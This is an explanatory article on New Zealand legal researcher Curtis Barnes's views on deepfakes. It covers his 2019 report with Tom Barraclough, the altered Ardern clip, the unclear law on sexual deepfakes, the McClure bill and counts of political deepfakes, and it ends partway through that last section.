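# Curtis Barnes's public commentary on deepfakes and AI in New Zealand

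## Curtis Barnes and the 2019 report on deepfakes

Curtis Barnes is a New Zealand legal researcher who has written and spoken publicly about deepfakes and the law. He and Tom Barraclough founded Brainbox, a research company and think tank that works on law, policy and new technology. *Brainbox Institute*, one founder's own account, dates the founding to 2018. Barnes holds a Master of Laws with distinction from the University of Otago and edits a journal on AI and ethics, according to his Lawfare contributor biography, *Curtis Barnes*. APO, an Australian policy library, also lists reports by him on other subjects, including disability access law and publishing court judgments as data, on its page *Curtis Barnes*.

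A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, a term for images, sound and video made or altered by computer.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is one way to make a picture of a person who doesn't exist. It consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The generator turns a string of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and the generator's images, and estimates the probability that each one is a real photograph. Training then adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and the generator to make its next images score higher. At first the images are noise, and the discriminator easily separates them from photographs. After many rounds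 the images have skin, teeth and hair in the right places, and ideally the discriminator can do no better than guess. The generator alone can then make a new face from each new string of random numbers.

In the Science Media Centre's *Deepfake and the law*, a collection of expert comments, Minh Nguyen, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, described how a network swaps one real person's face for another's. It learns the features of both faces, then maps the expressions of one person onto the face of the other.

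In *Perception inception*, Barnes and Barraclough (2019) examined how far New Zealand law already covered deepfakes. They researched the report for nine months with a grant from the New Zealand Law Foundation, consulting people in industry, universities and government. It came out in May 2019, two months after a gunman live-streamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, and in the same month as the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to curb violent extremist material online. Pressure for new internet law was high. Barraclough spoke for the pair at the launch, and every quotation in the press release, Scoop's *Resist rushing to new "deepfake" law, study finds*, is his. The report is a better record of Barnes's views at the time because it carries both names.

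### The framework, and Ernest Rutherford

Barnes and Barraclough defined synthetic media very broadly, as almost any digital audiovisual information. An ordinary phone photograph counts, because the phone's software combines data from its sensors, filters out noise and may remove red eyes. So does the first image of a black hole, which astronomers released in April 2019. They built it from the readings of eight radio telescopes, which detect waves that the eye can't see, and it was still reliable enough for science. DRCF's *The future of synthetic media*, a later paper from British regulators, includes text but covers only material that AI has at least partly generated. Much of Barnes and Barraclough's legal argument depends on how broad their definition is.

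Barnes and Barraclough proposed three categories of technology (capture, manipulation and display) and three conditions that affect the harm a clip can do (multiplicity, dissemination and the appearance of veridicality). They had considered working through imagined scenarios instead, but decided against it because new tools would soon date the scenarios and most of the deceptions could also be carried out with low-tech methods. Three conmen, for example, had recently taken more than eight million euros by impersonating the French foreign minister with make-up and a replica of his office.

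An advertisement for Spark, a New Zealand telecommunications company, is a good test of all six. It recreates Ernest Rutherford, the New Zealand-born physicist who died in 1937, to promote 5G mobile service. According to *Spark 5G*, a short account by Assembly, the studio behind the advertisement, staff found a copy of the 35mm film of a speech Rutherford gave in 1935 and built an accurate 3D digital model of him and the room. They recreated the lower half of his face, including his moustache, so that they could animate it to a new voice reading an advertising script. On that account, the studio used 3D modelling and animation, not machine learning, so the clip is synthetic media but not strictly a deepfake.

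Capture technologies turn light or sound into digital data. For the advertisement, this happened decades after the original filming, when the old film was digitised and, presumably, when a performer recorded the new script. The 1935 camera does not count because the framework covers only digital technology. Manipulation technologies change digital data, or generate data that looks as if a camera had produced it. Most of the work on the advertisement falls into this category, including the model, the new jaw and the animation. Display technologies turn the data back into light and sound. Barnes and Barraclough included both the finished file and the screen that plays it in this category.

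They use "veridicality" to mean looking or sounding like a reliable record of real events. The test is whether a reasonable person would believe that a camera or microphone had recorded what the clip depicts. Rutherford's image does well on this test because so much of it derives from a real film of a real man. The context makes deception less likely, since he died long before mobile phones and viewers know what an advertisement is. The same picture would be much more likely to deceive if someone extracted ten seconds, removed the branding and sent the result to a person who had never heard of Rutherford.

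Multiplicity means that many people may have contributed to the clip, in this case the film crew of 1935, the advertising agency Colenso BBDO, Assembly's modellers and animators, and Spark itself. If the clip did some harm, a court would have to decide who was responsible for which part of it. Dissemination means sharing the clip, which the framework treats separately from making it. A test version on a studio computer does little damage, but a national campaign might do more. A stranger who reposts the clip without its context commits another, separate act.

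Taking a clip apart in this way helps locate the harm (in the making, the content or the spreading) and then find a law that deals with it. The laws likely to apply to the Spark advertisement are copyright in the film and the rules against false endorsements in trade. Privacy law is harder to apply because Rutherford is dead. Barnes and Barraclough opposed giving people a property right in their own face and voice, though they acknowledged that such a right could pass to a person's heirs. They thought that copyright, or a possible future law of privacy for the dead, could serve the same purpose.

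### The argument against a deepfake law

Barnes and Barraclough's argument starts with phone photographs. If software alters every digital image, a law against altered images would apply to all of them. Parliament could target false images instead, but Barnes and Barraclough replied that whether a clip is false depends mostly on who showed it to whom, what they claimed about it and what the viewer already believed. A court can establish those things afterwards from evidence, but a statute that tried to define them in advance would probably cover films and satire too. New Zealand law forbids lying under oath, to obtain money and to sell goods, but not lying in general, so a general ban on false video would depart from that pattern.

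This argument works well against a crude test of "fake" or "real", but less well against the better proposals of the time. The Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Bill, which Senator Ben Sasse introduced in the United States in 2018, covered records that a reasonable observer would wrongly take for a real person's authentic speech or conduct. That definition did not depend simply on whether anyone had altered a file, and it is very close to the pair's own condition of veridicality. Their remaining complaint is that such bills are too broad and ambiguous, which careful drafting might fix.

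Existing law already covers many of the harms from deepfakes, often without anyone having to show that a clip is fake. At the launch, Barraclough counted "at least 16" relevant acts and formal guidelines.

| Law | What it can reach | Does falsity have to be shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act 1993 | Collecting, using or disclosing information about an identifiable person | No; wrong information also counts |
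| Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 | Online messages and posts that cause serious emotional distress | No, though a judge takes truth or falsity into account |
| Crimes Act 1961 | Blackmail, deception for gain, fabricated evidence | Not for blackmail; usually for deception |
| Harassment Act 1997 | A pattern of at least two acts against a person within twelve months | No |
| Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993 | Objectionable content | No |
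| Copyright Act 1994 | Copying or adapting someone else's work | No |
| Defamation | Publications that damage a reputation | It matters, because truth is a defence |
| Fair Trading Act 1986 | Misleading conduct and false endorsements in trade | The conduct must be misleading or likely to mislead |

The rest of their list consists of the Broadcasting, Electoral, Human Rights, Evidence and Bill of Rights Acts, Media Council and advertising industry standards, and social media platforms' rules.

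Privacy law is the most important part of this scheme. Barnes and Barraclough argued that false information can be personal information, even though privacy usually concerns true facts that someone wants to keep to themselves and a deepfake depicts something that never happened. They pointed out that the Privacy Act 1993, which Parliament has since replaced, gave people a right to seek correction of personal information about them. That right would have no purpose if wrong information were not personal information.

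A second difficulty is that faces are public. In *Hosking v Runting* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a couple could not stop a magazine publishing photographs of their young twins in a shopping street, because the pictures showed only what a passer-by could have seen. Barnes and his co-author responded by distinguishing the person from the record. Anyone may see a face in the street, but nobody could have seen an event that did not happen, so a fabricated record of it was never public. In 2019 this was their interpretation of the law rather than a ruling on a deepfake.

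The Bill of Rights Act protects the freedom to impart information "of any kind in any form", and Barnes and Barraclough treated synthetic media as one such form. They argued that "People calling for regulation of deepfakes are calling for censorship". Their example was Tom Sainsbury, a comedian who uses a face-swapping filter to play politicians such as Paula Bennett. Barraclough told the NZ Herald that "One person's great satire is another person's deceptive factual record". The loose meaning of "deepfake" added to the concern. Early in 2019 the *New Zealand Listener* had run an issue titled "Deep Fake" that was almost entirely about misinformation in general, and a statute that relied on the term might be interpreted just as broadly.

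The pair relied on several existing laws that also restrict speech. They defended those laws by arguing that Parliament had already debated the limits, and that courts and specialist bodies apply them with fair procedures. But a new statute would also go through Parliament, and courts would apply it too. The free-speech objection is therefore strong against a hasty or loosely worded law, but much weaker against a narrow one.

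The last step concerns enforcement. A victim may be unable to identify a clip's maker, who may live abroad. Legal action costs more than many cases are worth and takes far longer than a video takes to go viral. Few experts can examine a file and testify about it. Under the Harmful Digital Communications Act, a judge can order a person to take a clip down, publish a correction or apologise, but by then the clip may have spread worldwide, and few of its viewers will see the apology. None of these obstacles comes from a gap in the law, and Barnes and Barraclough expected a new law to face them all. They thought it might even make things worse by further burdening the same courts and agencies.

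They were probably right that a new offence would not cure these problems, but other legislation might still help. Parliament can decide who pays for a case, who investigates it and how quickly a platform must act, and the pair identified problems with all three.

### Concessions and first reactions

Barnes and Barraclough accepted that synthetic media posed a real threat, though not an existential one, and thought it likely that within five years most internet users would regularly consume realistic clips with no basis in reality. They claimed that existing laws apply to synthetic media, but declined to judge whether each law was adequate.

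They found that civil claims for breach of privacy would rarely help victims because of the cost, and that defamation was a remedy for people with money. The Privacy Act gave people no right to have information erased, and it was unclear whether generating an image of someone counted as "collecting" information about them. The Harmful Digital Communications Act did not apply to a clip that its maker kept private and never mentioned to anyone. They also warned that people choosing among so many statutes might "fall through the cracks", with each agency referring them to the next. This concession is awkward, since the same long list of statutes was their main evidence that New Zealand could wait.

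They did not rule out legislation either. They expected any necessary new law to be a "nuanced amendment to existing regulation", and they asked Parliament to clarify section 216G of the Crimes Act, on intimate visual recordings. They wanted the agencies to agree on who was responsible for what and to tell the public. They also wanted the agencies to consider their access to digital forensics, the technical examination of files for signs of alteration. They asked the Privacy Commissioner to start a public discussion about how far people can reasonably expect that nobody will make synthetic media of them without their consent.

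The first reactions were friendly. Colin Gavaghan, a law professor at Otago, wrote in the foreword that not every new risk needs new law. The Law Foundation had paid for the research, and Gavaghan held a chair in its name. The Science Media Centre gathered comments from three academics who declared no conflict of interest. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, agreed with the warning against knee-jerk regulation but was more worried than the pair about elections, especially the 2020 US presidential race. Nguyen thought that most people still couldn't make realistic video and that cloned voices were the more immediate danger, because scammers could use them over the phone.

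Donald Matheson, who teaches media and communication at Canterbury, supported the caution about new laws and wider powers for censors and police. He also wanted media companies and social platforms to label clips altered in ways that affect their authenticity. He thought the financial decline of journalism was a bigger problem, which lawyers could do little about, and that if the state was going to regulate anything, it should be the structure of the media market. The three academics made useful comments, but none of them worked in law or examined whether the statutes on the list would help a victim. Kris Faafoi, the minister for communications and digital media, told the NZ Herald that he generally agreed with the report's stance.

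## What Barnes told New Zealand media

Barraclough did most of the talking to journalists about the 2019 report. Barnes's known quotations on deepfakes all come from one newspaper interview in late 2021, about an altered clip of the prime minister.

### The interviews before the Ardern clip

On 21 May 2019 Barraclough discussed the new report on *Morning Report*, the public broadcaster RNZ's breakfast programme. RNZ's summary of the interview, *Deepfakes, synthetic media a threat to democracy* (2019), mentions only him.

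The NZ Herald also quoted only Barraclough at the launch. He summed up the pair's argument about privacy law as "the wrong personal information is still personal information". He said the report came partly from a fear that a deepfake attack on a political or business leader would provoke a "kneejerk" response from lawmakers. The Ardern clip was later a small-scale test of whether lawmakers would react that way.

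On 27 July 2020, Emile Donovan interviewed Barnes, Barraclough and Gavin Ellis, a media commentator and former newspaper editor, for RNZ's podcast *The Detail*. The accompanying article, RNZ's *The deep fake threat* (2020), quotes the other two guests but not Barnes. Barraclough thought the technology's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. He saw "a lot of room to be quite alarmed" about clips that put harmful words into a politician's mouth, but he also said that "the New Zealand law is pretty up to scratch". Ellis was more worried. He feared that such convincing disinformation would erode trust in the media and undermine democracy.

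The same article used "deepfake" loosely. Its examples included the Rutherford advertisement and a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Someone had slowed her speech and adjusted the pitch to make her seem drunk, which takes ordinary editing software and no machine learning. The Pelosi recording is an example of the low-tech deception that Barnes and Barraclough described in 2019, and a law aimed only at AI-made clips would not cover it.

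The pair also wrote *Deepfakes and synthetic media* (2021), a 15-page chapter in a book on new technologies and international security. In August 2021 their company, Brainbox, completed its *Report to the investor collaboration* for investors who had been pressing social media companies to act after the Christchurch attack. The report assessed how Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company, Alphabet, moderated content during crises over objectionable material. The NZ Herald was apparently referring to this report when it credited both men with an assessment of Facebook for the NZ Super Fund, the state's pension investment fund.

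### The clip and the Herald interview

The altered clip seemed to show Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister, smoking from a glass pipe. In *Does This Video Show New Zealand Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern Smoking?*, written for an American fact-checking site, Fowler (2021) traced the clip to Genuine Fake, a YouTube channel that had posted it in October 2020. Fowler also found what was probably the original footage, a May 2019 video of a different woman smoking cannabis in front of the same background. The clip's maker had put Ardern's face over hers.

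A cannabis joke was topical in October 2020. On the 17th, New Zealanders voted in a general election and a referendum on legalising recreational cannabis. Ardern had admitted in a debate that year that she had used the drug "a long time ago".

Few people saw the clip at first. It was one of the channel's most popular videos, with about 2,300 views when The Spinoff published *Someone is making terrible Jacinda Ardern deepfake videos* in January 2021. Another video put the faces of Ardern and her partner, Clarke Gayford, onto the lovers in *The Princess Bride*. A third turned Judith Collins, then leader of the opposition, into a grotesque villain from the *Austin Powers* films.

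By late 2021 other people were sharing the smoking clip with their own captions. One version that Fowler examined, captioned "NEW ZEALANDS PRIME MINISTER SMOKING CRACK", ran side by side with genuine footage of Ardern talking to Bill Gates in 2019. Another, captioned "Crack pipe? ... Such a role model", attracted attention in Australia, where News.com.au published an article about it. The NZ Herald then asked Barnes for his opinion.

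That interview probably took place in December 2021. The NZ Herald interpreted the clip as an attempt to mock Ardern over the Government's plan to stop the youngest generation from ever legally taking up smoking, which ministers announced on 9 December. The clip was more than a year older than that, so its creator can't have been mocking the plan, but the plan may explain why people revived the clip.

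Barnes also got the date wrong when he said that he and Barraclough had known of the clip "in May when it was published shortly before the referendum and election". May 2020 was five months before the vote, while October fits his description well. The error doesn't affect his argument, which depends on the link with the referendum. He seems to have been right that the drug was cannabis and not crack.

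Barnes told the NZ Herald that the video "has not changed our minds" and that he and Barraclough stood by their 2019 findings. He called the video "obviously fake" and "more akin to a political cartoon, or satire", and thought it might start an interesting discussion about drug policy. He considered the News.com.au article "unjustifiably alarmist" and compared it to scare stories from four years earlier. He said he and Barraclough knew of no deepfake-related event since then with a major strategic or political impact.

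He was more concerned about sexual deepfakes, saying that the law on them was still vague and that MPs had chosen not to fix it. The article's opening attributes the complaint that politicians had ignored warnings to Barraclough, but only Barnes is quoted saying so.

### Whether the clip was satire

Barnes's comparison with a cartoon continued an argument he and Barraclough had made in 2019 using the example of Tom Sainsbury, the comedian with the face-swapping filter. A blanket ban would catch Sainsbury's work, since he makes real politicians seem to say things they never said. But he is an easy case, because his audience knows he's a comedian and the filter is crude enough to be part of the joke.

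The Ardern clip is harder to classify as satire because its maker was anonymous and it used real footage of the room, the pipe and the woman's body. The pair's condition of veridicality, which depends on what a reasonable person would believe, helps explain why Barnes still read it as satire. The face was much less convincing than the rest of the footage. The Spinoff's writer thought anyone could see within seconds that it wasn't Ardern's, and added that she would never have worn those press-on nails. The scene was also implausible, since a prime minister close to an election is unlikely to film herself smoking cannabis for YouTube. The channel's name was another clue, and its "About" page openly described its videos as deepfakes. A reasonable person who found the clip there would not have believed it, so Barnes's description fits the original posting well.

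It fits the reposts less well. The reposters had taken the clip from a channel that announced its fakes and added captions that treated the scene as real. The Gates footage probably also made them more convincing, because it put Ardern's real face next to the false one and may have made the whole video look like news. The 2019 framework treats making a clip and spreading it as separate acts, so the reposts need to be assessed separately. Barnes didn't make this distinction in his quoted remarks, although a repost had prompted the interview. The original maker may have been joking, but that doesn't excuse someone who later presents the joke as evidence. Still, the face and the nails were just as wrong in the reposts, and a careful viewer could have noticed.

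"Satire" and "obviously fake" are also separate claims. DeepTomCruise, a TikTok account with 3.2 million followers at the time, shows a very convincing Tom Cruise making over-the-top statements, and TikTok has accepted it as parody. A clumsy fake can be a smear with no joke in it. Barnes's stronger point was that the clip was obviously fake, because a clip that deceives nobody creates no false record, whether or not it is funny.

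If the Ardern clip was obviously fake, a law limited to clips that would fool a reasonable observer, like the Sasse bill of 2018, would not have applied to it. The case for leaving the clip alone is therefore a good argument against banning all deepfakes, but it doesn't count against a narrower law.

Andrew Chen, a research fellow at the University of Auckland, was more worried about viewers. He told the NZ Herald that many deepfakes can convince members of the public "who aren't looking too closely". If it takes an expert to find the signs of editing, he said, disinformation can spread very quickly before anyone debunks it. Chen was talking about deepfakes in general, and he referred the Herald to the 2019 report on the question of new law. He disagreed with Barnes about how people watch video. The veridicality test is based on a reasonable viewer, while Chen had in mind someone who glances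 at a clip and passes it on. The Spinoff had already pointed out that people who believe conspiracy theories about Ardern would share the clip regardless of its quality.

The clip's history supports Chen's point about the delay. Fowler's fact check came out on 3 November 2021, about a year after the clip was first posted, and the clip was still attracting attention in Australia the following month. The evidence that it fooled many people is much weaker. The NZ Herald stated that it was convincing enough for the many who shared it, but the paper's only evidence was that people had viewed and shared it thousands of times. Some of them may have been laughing at it, and others may have disliked Ardern and not cared whether it was real. I think Barnes would have had a better defence if he had conceded that the clip deceived some viewers and argued that the harm was too small to justify a new statute,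 instead of calling it obviously fake.

The law firm Chapman Tripp later mentioned the clip alongside robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the January 2024 primary election. The robocalls have little in common with the clip, because the callers wanted voters to believe the message and stay at home, and nothing about it suggested a joke. Barnes's comparison with a cartoon would not apply to them. The firm also concluded that New Zealand law was "not well-positioned" to deal with deepfakes, which is almost the opposite of what Barraclough had told RNZ in 2020. The robocalls support that conclusion better than the Ardern clip does.

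The News.com.au article that annoyed Barnes also cited a more serious argument from *Weaponised deep fakes*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. According to the extracts in the NZ Herald, the institute expected deepfakes to make propaganda cheaper and faster to produce, so that propagandists could overwhelm an audience with "good enough" material without making any single item very plausible. Calling one clip obviously fake does not answer this argument, because a propagandist could flood the internet with equally crude clips. Barnes's other reply, that four years had passed without a major incident, is more relevant. It is strong evidence against predictions of imminent disaster, but weaker evidence against a forecast that costs would keep falling.

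### Brainbox after 2021

The Herald interview is Barnes's latest known public comment on deepfakes. He has made no known statements about generative AI, the systems in wide use since about 2022 that produce text, images, sound or video on request.

Brainbox continued to comment on these subjects through other people. In *AI is too important to ignore this election*, Robins (2023) criticised New Zealand's politicians for putting AI in the "too-hard basket" and said Brainbox saw AI as a powerful and delicate tool. In February 2024 Bella Stuart wrote a post for Brainbox about sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift and what they meant for New Zealand. *Fake Images, Real Harm*, a law article, cites the post under her name. In slides for a talk on AI policy, Barraclough recommended that the Government set clear expectations about whether it would legislate further. He also wanted it to build the technical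 skills needed to design and audit digital systems.

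## Sexual deepfakes and the gap Barnes identified in the law

Barnes made one complaint about the law itself in the Ardern interview. He told the NZ Herald that it was still unclear whether using a deepfake "to depict somebody as nude or having sex" was a crime. He said Brainbox, InternetNZ (the non-profit that runs the .nz domain), Netsafe (an online safety organisation) and the Privacy Commissioner had all told Parliament this.

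Barnes objected only that the law was unclear. He did not say that victims had no remedy, or that New Zealand needed a deepfake statute. Someone who wants few new laws can still object to an unclear one, because people should be able to find out in advance what is a crime.

### What counts as an intimate visual recording

The uncertainty comes from the term "intimate visual recording", which appears in two Acts. Sections 216G to 216N of the Crimes Act cover making, possessing and distributing such recordings. Section 22A of the Harmful Digital Communications Act, which Parliament added in 2022, makes it an offence to post one without the consent of the person shown.

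Both Acts define the term in much the same way. The recording may be in any medium and come from any device. It must show someone in a place where they would reasonably expect privacy, while they are naked, engaged in sexual activity, or doing something like showering or using the toilet. Film from a camera hidden in a changing room clearly qualifies. The definition is harder to apply if someone copies a woman's beach photograph from her Instagram account and uses an app to replace her swimsuit with a synthetic naked body. "Any medium" covers the resulting image, but the beach was not private and she was not naked there. Claire Graham pointed out in *Fake Images, Real Harm*, a 2025 law review article, that the definition seems to be about where the person really was and what their real body was doing.

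In 2019, Barnes and Barraclough asked Parliament to clarify whether section 216G was mainly about capture technologies or manipulation technologies, a distinction from their own framework. If it is about capture, the wrong is the filming, and the section does not cover a deepfake of someone whom nobody filmed naked. If it is about manipulation, making the image is enough. Parliament could have met their request by declaring that deepfakes were not covered, so the 2019 report was not a call to criminalise them. They also wanted consultation first, because the section carries criminal penalties and broad drafting might infringe the Bill of Rights Act.

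The answer matters because the alternative offence is much harder to prove. Under section 22 of the Harmful Digital Communications Act, a prosecutor must show that the defendant posted something intending to harm the victim, that it would have harmed an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position, and that it did harm the victim. "Harm" means serious emotional distress. Section 22A doesn't require proof of intended or actual harm, but it applies only to intimate visual recordings.

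*Police v B*, a case about real photographs that Graham discusses, shows how hard the distress test can be to meet. A man threatened to post pictures of his estranged wife unless she stayed away from other men and cancelled a protection order. He then opened a Facebook account in her name and posted semi-nude pictures of her. Despite evidence that she had become depressed and anxious, the judge was not satisfied that her distress was serious enough and dismissed the charges. After a successful appeal, the same judge reheard the case and dismissed it again. Under section 22A, most victims of genuine images no longer have to go through an inquiry into their distress, but a victim of a deepfake still may.

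The other statutes on the pair's 2019 list don't fill the gap very well. Bella Stuart, who later wrote about sexual deepfakes for Brainbox, examined the censorship regime in her honours dissertation. A Law Association of New Zealand article quotes her conclusion that the Court of Appeal has limited "objectionable" publications to those dealing with sexual activity, so a deepfake showing "mere nudity" could not qualify. In the same article, Arran Hunt, a digital law specialist, described the defamation and harassment statutes as "very court-heavy, expensive, and mostly civil remedies".

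### What Parliament did with the warning

Parliament had its best chance to settle the question in 2021, when the Justice Committee considered the member's bill from Labour MP Louisa Wall that created section 22A. Brainbox's submission to the committee is dated 21 April 2021. Two days later, the .nz non-profit InternetNZ cited Brainbox in its own submission, *Harmful Digital Communications (Unauthorised Posting of Intimate Visual Recording) Amendment Bill* (2021), for the point that it was unclear whether creating and spreading synthetic images of a person would be a crime under the bill.

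InternetNZ then proposed that the definitions include manipulated and synthetic recordings, with a defence for artistic or satirical work that harmed nobody. The Privacy Commissioner (2021) also made a submission supporting stronger sanctions and remedies for people whose intimate images others had posted.

According to Graham, Parliament specifically considered and rejected suggestions to include deepfakes in the definition. She cites a supplementary order paper, the document in which an MP proposes changes to a bill, for the second version of Wall's bill. The committee therefore seems to have sent the bill back to the House without the change. Graham also cites a debate on 15 February 2022, about two months after Barnes's interview, so MPs still had time to act on his complaint and did not. The bill received royal assent on 7 March 2022, according to New Zealand Parliament.

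Parliament's refusal to amend the law probably left victims worse off than if it had never considered the amendment. Before the refusal, a prosecutor could argue that the broad terms "any medium" and "any device" covered synthetic images, and Graham cites the 2019 report in support of that reading. Afterwards, a defence lawyer could reply that Parliament had considered the idea and rejected it. A court might not accept that reply, since MPs can reject an amendment for many reasons, such as wanting to deal with the subject separately. But few police officers would choose to build a case on a disputed reading of the law.

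### Graham's case for distinct offences

Graham starts from the principle that Parliament should create a crime only when the conduct is seriously harmful and no milder measure would deal with it properly. Barnes and Barraclough would have been sympathetic to this principle.

Graham argues that the harm lies in the lack of consent. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake takes away the subject's control over her own sexual expression and uses her as an object, which Graham thinks is wrong even before anyone shares the image. If she is right, the injury doesn't depend on deception. A sexual deepfake can humiliate a person even when every viewer knows it is fake. That matters for Barnes, whose main defence of the Ardern clip was that it was obviously fake.

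On milder measures, she finds that platforms usually act only after a victim finds and reports the image, while websites devoted to deepfake pornography have no incentive to act. Civil claims for defamation or breach of privacy require publication, so they don't help against someone who makes an image but doesn't share it. They are also expensive, as Barnes and Barraclough had already conceded, and claimants don't get the automatic name suppression that victims of sexual crimes receive.

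Graham therefore recommends offences of creating, distributing and threatening to distribute intimate images without consent, whether the images are real or manipulated. The prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that the subject did not consent, but would not have to prove intent to harm or actual distress. She would class the offences as sexual crimes.

Much of this builds on the amendment that Barnes accepted. Graham would keep the existing meaning of "intimate" and add express words about manipulated images, a small change of the kind the 2019 report allowed for. Criminalising the creation of deepfakes would not require a new offence either, because the Crimes Act already prohibits making an intimate visual recording, and a wider definition in that Act would cover making deepfakes.

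Graham's proposal on threats does go further. Blackmail law may cover a man who demands something in return for keeping an image private, but it less clearly covers one who only wants to frighten his victim. The phrase "ought to have known" would also be hard to reconcile with the pair's worry about broad criminal drafting, since it could convict someone who honestly but unreasonably believed that the subject had agreed. Graham replies that other sexual offences already work in a similar way.

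The pair's remaining point is that enforcing a new law would meet the same obstacles as enforcing the old ones. Graham accepts that offenders hide their location and live abroad, but replies that difficulty in some cases is no reason to leave the law as it is. She could have put this more strongly. Parliament cannot abolish anonymity on the internet, but it created one of the obstacles, the need to prove an intention to harm, and can remove it.

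### The first prosecution

A criminal case soon showed how much that obstacle matters. On 22 May 2026, Judge Paul Murray in the North Shore District Court sentenced a 21-year-old man to 24 months' intensive supervision for creating and sharing deepfake porn images, with reparations still to be decided. *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images* (Higgins, 2026) described the case as the country's first prosecution of its kind.

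Between June and October 2024, the man, then 19, took photographs from the social media accounts of four young women and altered them to make the women appear naked. One of them, Summer Murphy, who allowed the media to publish her name, told 1News that he had manipulated hundreds of her pictures. 1News' *'Yes, this kind of crime is sexual'* (2026) reported that he sent images to her friends and family and that dozens appeared on a pornography website. Murphy told the court that she had panic attacks and had reduced her social contact.

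Police charged him under the Harmful Digital Communications Act with posting images intending to cause harm, which carries a maximum of two years in prison or a fine of $50,000. They could charge him only because Murphy's father, Barry, an IT expert, tracked him down and got a confession that showed intent. Without a confession, Higgins noted, a defendant can say he meant the pictures as a joke or didn't expect anyone to take them seriously.

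The case gives some support to Barnes and Barraclough's general position, because an Act that Parliament passed in 2015, before the word "deepfake" existed, was enough to punish a serious case. Wong was therefore mistaken in suggesting, in *Deepfakes and New Zealand's Law*, an explainer for a student legal group, that victims cannot pursue charges under the Act unless the material is genuine. But the law is not working well if it depends on the victim's father being an IT expert and the culprit confessing. The case also did not settle the question that Barnes raised in 2021, since the charges did not depend on the meaning of "intimate visual recording".

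One of the five charges concerned harm to Barry Murphy himself, because an altered family photograph showed him, clothed, with his daughter. An offence about intimate images would not have covered his distress, because he was not the one shown naked. That is a good reason to keep section 22 whether or not the definition changes.

### The McClure bill

Two days before the sentencing, Parliament voted unanimously to give a first reading to a member's bill by ACT MP Laura McClure. When her bill was first drawn from the ballot in 2025, she showed Parliament a fake nude image she had made of herself.

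New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026) extends the definition of an intimate visual recording, in both Acts, to include a recording that someone has "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent and that "appears to show" the person naked, in underwear, in sexual activity, or washing, dressing or using the toilet. The new wording does not require a private place. The "subject" is anyone who is, or appears to be, in the recording. The existing offences in the Crimes Act and section 22A would then apply to synthetic images, and prosecutors would not need to prove an intention to harm.

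This directly answers the question from 2019 by including manipulation. The bill creates no new agency or separate offence, and the word "deepfake" appears only in its title and explanatory note. Wong said it also restricts threats to share images, but nothing in the text does that. In form, the bill is much closer to what Barnes and Barraclough said they could accept than to the general deepfake law they opposed. Barnes has made no known comment on it.

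McClure's main argument is about policing. On 22 July 2026 she told the select committee that police had to prove an intent to cause harm and that, in some cases she knew of, they "don't tend to take this any further" (Otago Daily Times, *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation*, 2026). Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, had told RNZ (2025) that New Zealand was behind many other countries. Britain, for example, already prohibited sharing intimate deepfakes without consent or threatening to share them.

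David Harvey, a retired District Court judge, has doubted that the bill is needed. The May 2026 sentence is the best evidence for this view because it shows that a prosecution can succeed under the present law. But the case is also good evidence for the bill, given what it took to prove intention, and the bill's supporters have the stronger argument.

A stronger objection is that the definition may be too wide. It has no exception for satire, and it applies whether or not a reasonable viewer would believe the image. An AI-made caricature of a minister in his underpants might qualify. Adding the pair's veridicality test would be a poor solution because it would also excuse crude fakes made to degrade a private person. The defence InternetNZ suggested in 2021 would allow the caricature without removing the victim's protection.

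In another respect, the definition looks too narrow, because its wording on consent refers to making the image. If a woman lets her partner make a synthetic nude of her and he later posts it against her wishes, the new wording doesn't seem to apply, although Graham's proposal would cover her. The Helen Clark Foundation (2026), a think tank, supported the bill with "one small change" so that the law would treat deepfakes and real intimate images alike. ECPAT NZ, a child protection charity, also thought the definition too narrow in *Strengthening the definition of "intimate visual recording"* (2026).

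Other supporters wanted controls on the software. An analysis published by 1News (2026) called criminalisation an important first step but argued that reducing the number of sexual deepfakes would also require regulating the technology. Mana Mokopuna, the children's commission, asked in its *Submission to the Social Services and Community Select Committee* (2026) for an online safety regulator and a ban on "nudify" apps, which make clothed people appear naked. These measures go well beyond amending a definition. The pair's free-speech argument would count against restricting general face-swapping tools, which comedians also use, but it gives little reason to allow an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs.

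An incident in June 2026 suggests what the bill might change. Ario Nepia learned that photographs of her family were in a gallery alongside AI-made pornography depicting members of her community. 1News' *Mum's horror at whānau photos found among deepfake porn images* reported a public apology stating that the person involved had received the material, not created it. The Harmful Digital Communications Act offences cover posting, so they would not apply to receiving it alone. Under the wider definition, the Crimes Act's rules on possession might apply to the pornographic images, but not to Nepia's ordinary family photographs.

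In August 2026 the bill was still before the Social Services and Community Committee, whose report was due on 19 November, according to the New Zealand Parliament. A general election was due that year, and unfinished bills lapse when a Parliament ends unless the next one reinstates them. The bill's status in December 2026 is therefore uncertain.

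## Elections, public trust and the detection of fakes

In late 2021, Barnes said that he and Barraclough knew of no deepfake event with a major strategic or political impact. His remark covered roughly the previous four years, when making a convincing deepfake still took some skill. Generative AI has since removed most of that difficulty, so the years after 2021 are a harder test of the claim, although Barnes is not known to have repeated it. The word "impact" is also vague. Deepfakes could be common but change hardly any votes, and even those that change no votes could make people doubt genuine recordings.

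### How common political deepfakes are

In *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, a research paper for the New South Wales Parliament, Roth and Gotsis (2026) cited two counts of political deepfakes. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a joint project of university and private researchers, held 114 deepfakes when it opened in January 2024 and 2,201 by 20 April 2026. Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices and deepfake detection, counted 453 political incidents worldwide in 2025, about a quarter of the deepfake incidents it found.

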